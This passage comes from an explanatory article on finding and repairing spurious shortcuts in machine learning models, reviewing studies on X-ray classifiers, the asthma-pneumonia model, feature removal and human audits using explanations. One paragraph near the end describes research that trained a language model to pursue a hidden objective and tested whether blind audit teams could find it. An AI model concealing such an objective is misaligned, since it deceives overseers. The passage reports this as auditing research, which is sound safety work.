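Choosing hospitals from the same area is not enough. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Spanish images instead, the networks also did badly on images from elsewhere. The negative X-rays came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets covered different periods. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data does not necessarily help and recommends checking data quality before training.

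There is some evidence that careful collection works. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports tests of four COVID-19 X-ray datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The tests found both differences in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in the other three, which medical professionals curated. But the tests cover only two possible shortcuts, so a dataset could pass even if its markers or patient positions revealed the diagnosis.

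Janizek also warned that a model "might appear to behave well" on a handful of X-rays, and that its faults become clear only over many images (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

### The model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule was correct for the training data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this care was effective enough that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have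 denied them the care that lowered their risk.

Although the project's neural networks were its most accurate models, the researchers decided not to try them on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they worried that a network might have learned other dangerous patterns they could not see.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that is readable by design. Its prediction, on the log-odds scale, is

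baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ describes how a pair of features acts together. The model had 46 features and ten pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 terms. Unlike a post hoc explanation, these curves are the model itself, and nobody has to test whether they describe it correctly. On 4,352 held-out patients its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the researchers gave up no accuracy to get a readable model.

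The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. The model could not show why, and an engineer who saw only the curve might have suspected swapped labels. In the 2017 talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule at a meeting. They thought it was probably a true pattern, and added that people with asthma may also notice breathing problems sooner and seek help earlier. This explanation is informed judgment, and no experiment separated the effect of earlier care from that of intensive care.

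To repair the model, an engineer can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so she can remove one without biasing the predictions overall. Caruana and colleagues report no accuracy for an edited model. Held-out patients would be a poor test because those with asthma had received the same intensive care, so the original model would predict their survival better than a repaired one. A fair test would need patients who had not received the extra care, and doctors cannot ethically withhold it to collect data.

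Caruana recommends keeping such variables in a model that people can read and edit rather than deleting them from the data, partly because other features may carry the same information. For example, a model retrained without the asthma column could identify some of the same patients from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which the dataset also records. The right repair depends on the model's purpose. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under normal care should keep the asthma term unchanged.

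In the other curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. Caruana and colleagues proposed investigating both effects before removing either. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, which meant that the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

### What can go wrong when the engineer drops a feature

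Dropping a column is the simplest repair, and for the collections code it does no real harm. The repair is harder when the spurious signal is still present while the model is in use. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that accuracy can fall even if the dropped feature adds no information to the others.

Their smallest example has an outcome y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a constant. The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this case, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The model without s puts a weight of 2 on z₁, while the model with s puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. Neither model puts any weight on z₂ itself, which was zero in training.

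Now take a new case with z₁ = z₂ = 1, where the correct answer is 4:

| | Value of s | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| α = −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, dropping s makes the prediction worse, because s happened to carry the right information about z₂. In the second row, dropping it helps. The training case is the same in both, so the engineer could not have told from it which situation she was in.

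Khani and Liang then trained networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. One version also received a separate field saying whether the person was wearing earrings. These are the average accuracies over 50 runs:

| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings field | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
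| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, but it rose by much more for the people for whom the shortcut had failed. The one-point drop also applies only if earrings go with lipstick as often in use as in training. When the researchers set the earrings field to the less favourable value for each photograph, the first version's accuracy dropped to 66.7%. The second version ignores the field, so its accuracy stayed at 82.5%. But the photographs can still show earrings, and this test does not check whether the network uses them.

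In a model that detects toxic comments, removing 17 words for groups of people, such as "gay", lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some comments are offensive only because of the group they mention, so the removed words were partly valid evidence of toxicity.

Dropping one spurious feature can also make a model depend more on another. Khani and Liang gave the lipstick network a hair-colour field as well as the earrings field. Changing the earrings field could lower the network's accuracy by 15.4 points when it had both fields, and by 16.8 points when it had no hair-colour field. That shift is small, but the classifier of newsgroup posts that Ribeiro and colleagues studied shifted more obviously, from relying on message headers to relying on the names of frequent posters. The engineer therefore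 needs new explanations after a repair.

She can recover some of the lost accuracy with unlabeled data. In the method Khani and Liang tested, the original model labels extra examples, and a new model without the spurious feature trains on these and the examples with real labels. With up to 50,000 extra photographs, accuracy on the lipstick task rose from 82.5% to 83.2%. The method helped less with the toxic comments. More labeled data may also help. In their experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

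### Changing the training examples

The engineer can't remove a source tag from a photograph by dropping a column. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) compares several alternatives. The most obvious is to delete the affected pictures and retrain the model. This also discards any useful information in those pictures, which matters most when data are scarce. For the horse classifier, it would remove about a fifth of the horse pictures.

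Instead of deleting the pictures, the engineer can add the tag to pictures of every class and continue training. The tag then becomes a poor predictor of the class, which encourages the model to use other features. The proportions matter, since the network that Bacha and George trained relied more on a coloured patch as more of the dog pictures contained it. She can also add copies of the affected pictures with the tag covered by noise. Both methods need an artefact that she can add or cover convincingly, which is easy with a tag but much harder with the way a patient stands in front of an X-ray machine.

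Khani and Liang prove, in a linear setting, that a model can still put weight on a spurious feature when the data are balanced so that the feature and the label are statistically independent. This happens because the feature's effect also depends on the other features. After balancing the data, the engineer should therefore repeat the original test, pasting the tag on a car again, to check whether the problem is solved.

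A third method from Anders and colleagues works inside a trained network. They collect some pictures with the artefact and some without, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups using one layer's output values. The classifier's weights give a direction that represents the artefact. An extra layer then suppresses that direction before the values reach the next layer. This needs almost no new training and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. However, if that direction also carries useful information, the model loses that too.

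### Penalising attributions during training

Engineers can also tell a model during training which parts of the input it should not use. Anders and colleagues describe two such methods, one by Ross and colleagues and one by Rieger and colleagues. Both add a penalty to the loss that training tries to minimise. A simple version is

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ aᵢ²

where aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, the sum covers only the features that somebody has marked as forbidden, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

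If the attribution is a gradient, the loan model's attribution for the collections code is the code's weight, 3, so the penalty is 9λ. A large λ would push the weight close to zero during training, which has nearly the same effect as dropping the column. If the file also contained an exact copy of the column and the engineer had marked only the original, the weight could move to the copy.

Unlike dropping a column, the penalty can apply to a different region of each photograph, such as the bottom left corner in one and the top right in another. The model can still use pixels in the same positions in other photographs. However, somebody has to know about the artefact first and then mark the regions. The laboratory that audited the COVID-19 models has developed related tools, called attribution priors, for building expert knowledge into training.

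Anders and colleagues warn that these penalties do not guarantee a repair. They cite work showing that a model can be altered to produce almost any attribution map while its predictions stay the same. A penalty might therefore remove the tag from the heatmap without stopping the model from using it. Since the model was trained to produce a clean heatmap, getting one is not evidence that the repair worked. The engineer has to edit the tag and see whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

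### Changing a model's internal components

The tests so far change the input. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when practitioners can instead change the model's internal signals, a technique called activation steering. They interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used steering before.

The participants worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers' tool uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits CLIP's internal numbers into components that people can often interpret, such as "woman" or visible text. It ranks the components by their attribution for one prediction and shows example images for each. A slider m changes a component's activation from a to a(1 + m), so −1 switches it off and +1 doubles it. The user then reruns the prediction to see the result.

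Each participant had to correct two faults. In the first, words in the picture overrode what it showed. In the second, changing the person in a picture from a man to a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. For each fault, they started with only attributions and got the sliders later.

With attributions alone, all eight participants looked for components that seemed connected with the mistake. Once they had the sliders, all eight changed at least one component to test it, and six stated a hypothesis first. Seven mainly switched off suspicious components. Six now based their trust on how the model responded, while the two who had expressed strong trust earlier did so because the explanations seemed plausible. All eight corrected both predictions, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the first fault and 1.5 for the second.

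This success rate is weak evidence about harder problems, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Both faults were easy to guess from the pictures. Every participant also saw attributions before sliders, so practice may explain some of the change. One participant corrected the first prediction after four attempts without recognising the fault or finding the component responsible, so a corrected prediction does not prove that the diagnosis is right. An engineer could compare the effect of switching off the suspected component with that of switching off unrelated ones, much as DeGrave and colleagues used random patches.

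Correcting a model's output for one picture also doesn't mean the model is repaired. Three participants said the change might not work on other data, and one wanted results for a full test set. Three worried that changing one component could affect others. One of them suggested that the tool show a score for the whole model after each change, so that users could judge whether a local correction was worth its wider effects.

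## Can engineers find a defect they do not already suspect?

In most of the repairs described so far, someone noticed something odd in an explanation and turned out to be right. These cases can't show how often people look at an explanation of a faulty model and notice nothing, because people don't report faults they missed. To measure that, researchers plant a defect in a model, show the model to people who don't know about the defect, and see how they respond.

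### Wolves in the snow

The best-known favourable result comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned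 snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Of the 15 students who had not mentioned snow at first, at least 13 did so after seeing the explanations. The effect is large, but some of it may come from a second look at the pictures, because no group looked twice without explanations. The defect was also easy to find, because snow fills much of a photograph and has an obvious name, and the two mistakes had already led 12 students to suspect it. A leaked feature such as the collections code makes the predictions correct, so there are no such mistakes to raise suspicion.

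In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers with a version trained after they had removed many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about atheism and Christianity (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowdworkers with no expertise in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the cleaned version, which an engineer going by held-out accuracy would have rejected.

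Other crowdworkers then improved the original classifier by marking words it should not use. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes, and after three rounds the classifier did much better on the websites. In an earlier study cited by Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice the problem.

These results show that people without technical training can recognise a bad reason for a prediction when that reason is a word like "Posting". But choosing between a faulty model and a cleaner one is easier than an audit, where the engineer usually has no clean copy to compare the model with.

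### People who saw the fault but did not reject the model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested separately whether an explanation shows a defect and whether people act on it, which the wolf test had combined. They trained a network on pictures in which they had placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried assigned much of the importance to the background.

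For the human part of the study, 54 people played the role of quality-assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
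|---|---|---|---|
| No planted defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the model that relied on the background, most participants said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Some still recommended the model despite noticing this symptom. They rejected the other defective models more firmly, mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. A model that relies on the background can still name the right breed when the background is the usual one, so the heatmap may be the only clue.

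The heatmaps were of little use for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of the same training picture from two networks, one that had learned it with the correct label and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means identical. An engineer looking for wrong labels is better off checking similar training samples. The study also reports ratings only from people who saw heatmaps, so it can't show how much the heatmaps helped.

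### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

In both experiments, the defect was obvious once somebody looked at the right picture. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when an engineer doesn't know what to look for. They imagined that she receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

The researchers trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis in the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each training set, they added a signal to every picture of a chosen class. The signal was either a small text tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a slight blur of the background. In the hand X-rays, the chosen class was pre-puberty.

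Before testing any explanation, they checked that each network had really learned the signal. They defined a spurious score for a signal c and its class j:

score = P(the model predicts j after c is added | it did not predict j before)

The pictures used for the score do not already contain the signal. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

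T3, T4, T5 and T6 have no collections code, and the loan model predicts repayment for all of them. Adding the code raises their scores to 2.5, 1.25, 1.0 and 0.75, which changes all four predictions to default, so the model's spurious score for the code is 1. An engineer can run this test on any model, but only for a signal she has already thought of.

### How the explanations performed

Adebayo and colleagues next compared heatmaps from spurious and normal networks, using a standard index of how alike two images look. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They calculated three main measures:

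- Known-signal detection compares a spurious network's heatmap of a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the heatmaps that a spurious and a normal network give for a picture without the tag. A high value is bad, because the defective network's map then looks like a sound one's.
- False alarm compares the heatmaps that the two networks give for a picture with the tag. A high value is bad here too, because the map looks much the same whether or not the network uses the tag.

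They also compared the normal network's map of a tagged picture with the ideal tag-only map. If these are similar, the map points to a tag that the network ignores. The values for the hand X-rays were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
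| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network against tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row shows that all four methods could find the tag when a tagged picture was available. Guided Backprop did best on this measure but worst on the other three. It is also one of the methods that had failed the randomisation tests.

The bottom row is more worrying. For plain gradients, the match with the tag-only map was 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it ignored the tag. For the dog breeds, the match was higher for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag, unless a test on edited pictures confirms it.

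The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal, but by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two networks' maps looked rather different. That difference wouldn't by itself warn an engineer of a defect, because she normally has only one of the two networks, and maps from equally sound networks can also differ. She would have to see something wrong in the defective network's map alone, which this measure doesn't test.

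None of the methods worked on the blur. For the hand X-rays, known-signal detection dropped to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the heatmaps did not reveal the signal even to someone who knew about it. A heatmap can show which parts of an image affect a network's output, but a blur is a property of a whole region rather than an object in it.

### Why the engineer has to choose the right case

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation, and both depended on the same prior knowledge. One was TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept affects the model's score for a class. The engineer collects pictures of the concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. TCAV then finds a direction for the concept inside the network, much as Anders and colleagues did for artefacts, and calculates how the score changes along that direction.

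TCAV detected the network's reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it missed the reliance on the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for a spurious network were statistically indistinguishable from those for a normal one. An engineer who had not thought to test for a tag would have seen only sensible medical concepts and no sign of the defect.

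Software can also look for concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. In tests, this method isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

They also ranked training samples by influence. For a picture with the signal, more of the top-ranked samples contained it with the defective network than with the normal one, as an auditor would hope. But more of them also came from the correct class, so the defective network looked better on the same-class test that Hanawa and colleagues used to judge similarity measures. An engineer who checks only that the neighbours have the right label could therefore take an effect of the defect as evidence that the network is sound.

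For all three kinds of explanation, Adebayo and colleagues advise testing a suspected signal directly. For heatmaps, this means taking a picture that contains the signal and explaining the model's output for the class the signal goes with. An engineer who suspects no particular signal can't do this deliberately, but she may do it by accident. If she samples cases from the contaminated training set, every pre-puberty X-ray will have the tag. The cause-for-concern measure applies to a harder situation, in which she sees only clean pictures. Reading explanations of training samples as well as new cases is therefore an easy precaution, though she must still recognise the tag as a problem.

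### How 200 people rated the models

The second half of the 2022 study examined whether people recognise such problems. It had 200 participants: 30 machine learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 others who reported major familiarity with the field, and 99 who had little or none.

They rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment, again from 1 to 5. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group blind. Within each group, participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training samples, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

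| Explanation | Blind, normal model | Blind, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential samples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods were effective for blind participants, because even with explanations they did not clearly reject the spurious model. But blind participants who saw an explanation did rate that model lower than those who saw only predictions, with a median of 3 (the middle of the scale) compared with 4. The difference in average ratings was statistically significant for all three methods.

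With influential samples, blind participants rated both the spurious model and the normal model a 3, which looks like general caution. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they rated the spurious model one point below the normal one. This is modest evidence that some of them noticed something, but the lower rating would not have stopped the model from being deployed.

Only participants who had been warned about possible signals and saw TCAV scores rated the defective model as low as 2. They also rated the normal model lower, at 3 instead of the unwarned TCAV group's 4. The gap between the two models was one point with or without the warning, so the warning may mostly have made people stricter rather than helped them spot the defect.

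A one-point gap is also weak evidence. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one, and nothing about the defect explains that difference. Median ratings on a five-point scale are coarse, and they don't show how many participants could have named the spurious signal, which would matter more for an audit than a general feeling of doubt.

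### Data scientists who trusted the charts

About half of those 200 people had never trained a model, so professionals might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists and machine learning researchers at a large technology company work with the census income data. Five used SHAP charts, and the other six used a readable model of the same type as the one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

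Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people with high incomes, as if somebody had filled in missing values carelessly, which produced a spike at 38 in the charts. They asked participants directly about each problem area and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

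| Planted problem | How many of the 11 noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| The same type of employer under three names | 1 |
| Two columns with the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours put into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 used to make predictions today | 10 |
| Twenty errors too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The participants did well on the last two, which they could work out by thinking about the task. For the four problems in the columns themselves, they noticed 11 out of a possible 44. This is discouraging, because the questions pointed them to the right columns. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding that it made sense. On average, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out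 of 7.

Plotting attributions against values is supposed to help engineers find irregularities like the spike at 38. The chart showed the spike correctly, but several people made up a reason for it or simply accepted it. Some said they trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real charts. Few people in either group mentioned suspicions. Overall, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

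Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and 1.9% could do so for the global ranking. Participants with more experience read the explanation charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Those who used the readable model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, so part of the problem may be how SHAP presents its results.

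### Did the tools make things worse?

Neither part of that study had a group that worked without the tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added one. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five set-ups, all using the census data with two of the earlier problems planted in it, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model:

| Set-up | Correct answers | Minutes spent on the questions |
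|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| Charts from a readable model | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 |

All four groups with tools did significantly worse than the group without them. Their scores look even poorer compared with random guessing, which would have averaged 40% because two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

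The What-If Tool offered both SHAP scores and a search for the nearest opposite-class case here, so it came closest to the full range of checks an auditor needs, but it did no better than static charts. Participants found the interactive tools hard work, and one called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate".

The researchers' explanation is that people settle for an answer that seems good enough, and that a finished chart makes one easy to find. In the groups with tools, most of the wrong answers looked right on the chart or fitted common beliefs about income.

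The group without tools still had code for calculating some explanations and could open hints, one of which included a chart. Its members used about three hints each, compared with one or two in the groups with static charts. They also read more documentation and wrote more of their own code. The study therefore mostly compares people who received finished charts with people who had to investigate for themselves. The multiple-choice questions also tested general understanding, and the scores don't show how many people found the planted problems.

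If an engineer writes down which features she expects to matter, and in which direction, before she opens the chart, she will find it harder to accept whatever it shows. None of these studies tested this practice, but it matches the hypothesis-first approach to confirming a defect.

### Heatmaps or similar training pictures?

All of these studies tested people on features far more often than on training samples. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared the two in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They asked 320 non-experts to decide whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most also saw either a heatmap or the three training pictures from the predicted class that were most similar in the network's internal representation.

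A third of the test pictures were correctly labelled, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third contained tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier. The average accuracies were:

| Extra information | General pictures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap of the pixels that most raise confidence | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
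| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar pictures helped most with general objects. If the classifier labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, three photographs of real lorikeets made the mistake obvious, whereas a heatmap only highlighted the bird. A separate program produced the heatmaps in the fourth row by finding the main object in the picture, without any information about the classifier, and they were about as useful as GradCAM's.

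Similar pictures made people less accurate on dog breeds, because most people can't tell a Gordon setter from a similar mountain dog. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the altered pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues left these out and weighted the others by how often they would occur in practice, people shown similar pictures scored 82.9%, higher than any other group and slightly higher than the classifier alone (81.1%).

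They repeated the test on general pictures with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who saw similar pictures averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction as in the earlier test, but the groups are tiny.

This gives engineers a reason to look at training samples more often. It is only indirect evidence about audits, though, because the participants were looking for wrong predictions. A planted tag or a leaked code produces correct predictions for bad reasons, and three similar pictures with the right label could make such a prediction look more convincing. The study also didn't test the nearest picture from the opposite class.

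### When can an explanation improve a decision?

The mixed results raise the question of when explanations could help at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, answer it with decision theory. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth and always chooses the best action. Her expected result with information V is

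R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

where a is an action, s is the true state of affairs and u(a, s) is how good the action turns out to be. The value of the information is R(V) minus the result she could expect without it.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the features and the prediction has no value to someone who already has both and makes full use of them, because she could have worked out everything in it herself. An explanation of a particular case can therefore help people only when they don't use all the information in front of them.

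An audit is different because the unknown is the model itself. Two models can make the same prediction for the same loan, one because of the collections code and the other because of debt, and nobody could tell them apart from that loan and its prediction alone. An attribution can distinguish them because it also uses the model's response to altered inputs, or its internal values. The proof assumes that the explanation depends only on the features and the prediction, so it doesn't rule out this benefit. An engineer could get the same information by running the model on altered inputs herself, but an attribution can show her which features to test first.

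An explanation is useful only if it could change what an engineer does. Suppose one model in five is defective. Releasing a sound model gains 1 unit, releasing a defective one loses 3, and holding a model back gains nothing. With no further information, she should release every model, for an average gain of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 units per model.

Now suppose that an explanation looks suspicious for 90% of defective models. Its value depends on how often it also looks suspicious for sound ones:

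| Sound models that look suspicious | Average gain from releasing suspicious models | Best action for suspicious models | Total average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14 | hold back | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.56 − 0.54 = 0.02 | release | 0.20 |

If the explanation gives false alarms for half of the sound models, it raises her average gain from 0.2 to 0.34. If it gives them for 70%, it still carries information, but she would release every model anyway, so it adds no gain. The high false-alarm values in the 2022 study therefore matter as much as the failures to detect a signal. A follow-up test that clears sound models, such as removing the tag, can restore the explanation's value.

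Guo and colleagues also distinguish between what people could gain from explanations and what they do gain, and reanalyse two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Word heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and showing similar reviews raised it by 8, but heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by 2 points at most. Explanations had little to add there because people were already good at the task, whereas they were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews.

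The same framework can compare types of explanation before anyone runs a study. In a simulated decision about chest X-rays, the nearest example with the same predicted label and the nearest example with a different one each provided more useful information on its own than LIME or SHAP. All four provided much less useful information than the X-rays and patient records, so a doctor could not have relied on the explanation alone.

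### Blind audits of language models

Most of these experiments are a poor match for a modern audit. The ones with images used classifiers whose designs are now old, and the others used newsgroup posts, census data or online reviews. Many participants had little or no expertise, and they usually worked for minutes on a model they had never seen before. An engineer with several days, her own training data and permission to run tests might do considerably better.

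In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internal values and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This is the most encouraging result for people who don't know what they are looking for. But four teams is a small sample, and because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the comparison can't show how much the training data contributed. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, unlike an engineer doing a routine check.

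Guo and colleagues built a much simpler audit on the same idea. They trained two small networks on online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. The judge saw a comment and the most important internal components that a sparse autoencoder had found, then had to decide which kind of network it was auditing. In theory, three components provided nearly all the useful information.

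The judge gained little from the components. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three of them and by 4 with five. The judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, and its instructions named toxicity as the thing to look for. Even with that instruction and nearly complete evidence, it missed most of the possible improvement, so a better explanation method would not have been enough by itself. Guo and colleagues suggest training people to use explanations better.

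## How does explaining a decision to a customer differ from auditing the model?

The people in those experiments could reject a model or ask for more tests. A customer whose loan application a model has refused can do neither. She has a single decision about herself and, usually, a letter with the reasons. An engineer may start from the same attribution, but the two of them need different things from it:

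| | Engineer auditing the model | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model sound? | Why did you refuse me, and what can I do? |
| Knowledge | Knows the features and the model, but not the people in the data | Knows her own circumstances, but not the model |
| Unit | Patterns over many cases | One decision |
| Tolerance for error | Can live with false alarms, because she tests each suspicion | Needs the reason to be right, because she can't test it |
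| What she may see | Usually the model and all the training data | Her own data and the reasons, but not other people's records |
| What happens next | Approval, repair or retraining | An appeal, a correction or a change in her finances |

Suppose an attribution method names the wrong main reason for 5% of predictions. An engineer who reads 200 explanations will see about ten wrong ones but will still notice any pattern in the other 190. A lender that refuses 10,000 people will send 500 of them a wrong reason. Each of them sees only their own letter and may spend a year paying off a debt that had little to do with the refusal.

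The customer does have one advantage, which is that she knows her own details. If the lender has recorded her income as $4,000 instead of $40,000, she will notice at once, while an engineer looking at the same row has no way to know that the figure is wrong.

### The collections code in a refusal letter

The collections code should be blank when someone applies for a loan. Suppose a mistake in joining two tables fills it in for a new applicant whose debt and missed payments match loan A's. Her application then looks exactly like loan A, and the lender refuses her.

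The code's large attribution leads an engineer to the leaked field and the faulty join. For the applicant, "collections code" accurately describes what the model used but is useless as advice, because the code records a default on a loan she hasn't received yet and she can't do anything to remove it. At best, she may recognise that the code can't be true of her and complain.

If staff see this reason before the letter goes out, the lender should not issue the decision, even with better wording. Staff should clear the field and score the application again, which gives −0.75 and an approval. They should then look for other refusals with the same fault. If the lender has already sent such letters, it has to reopen those cases as well as repair the model.

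### Why must a customer's counterfactual be feasible?

When the engineer deletes the code to test the model, she doesn't care whether a borrower could make that change. The applicant does, and as long as the code stays in her file, nothing else she does will help. Even with the lowest debt and the fewest missed payments in the training data, both −1, her score would be

−1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 = 0.5

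and the model would still refuse her.

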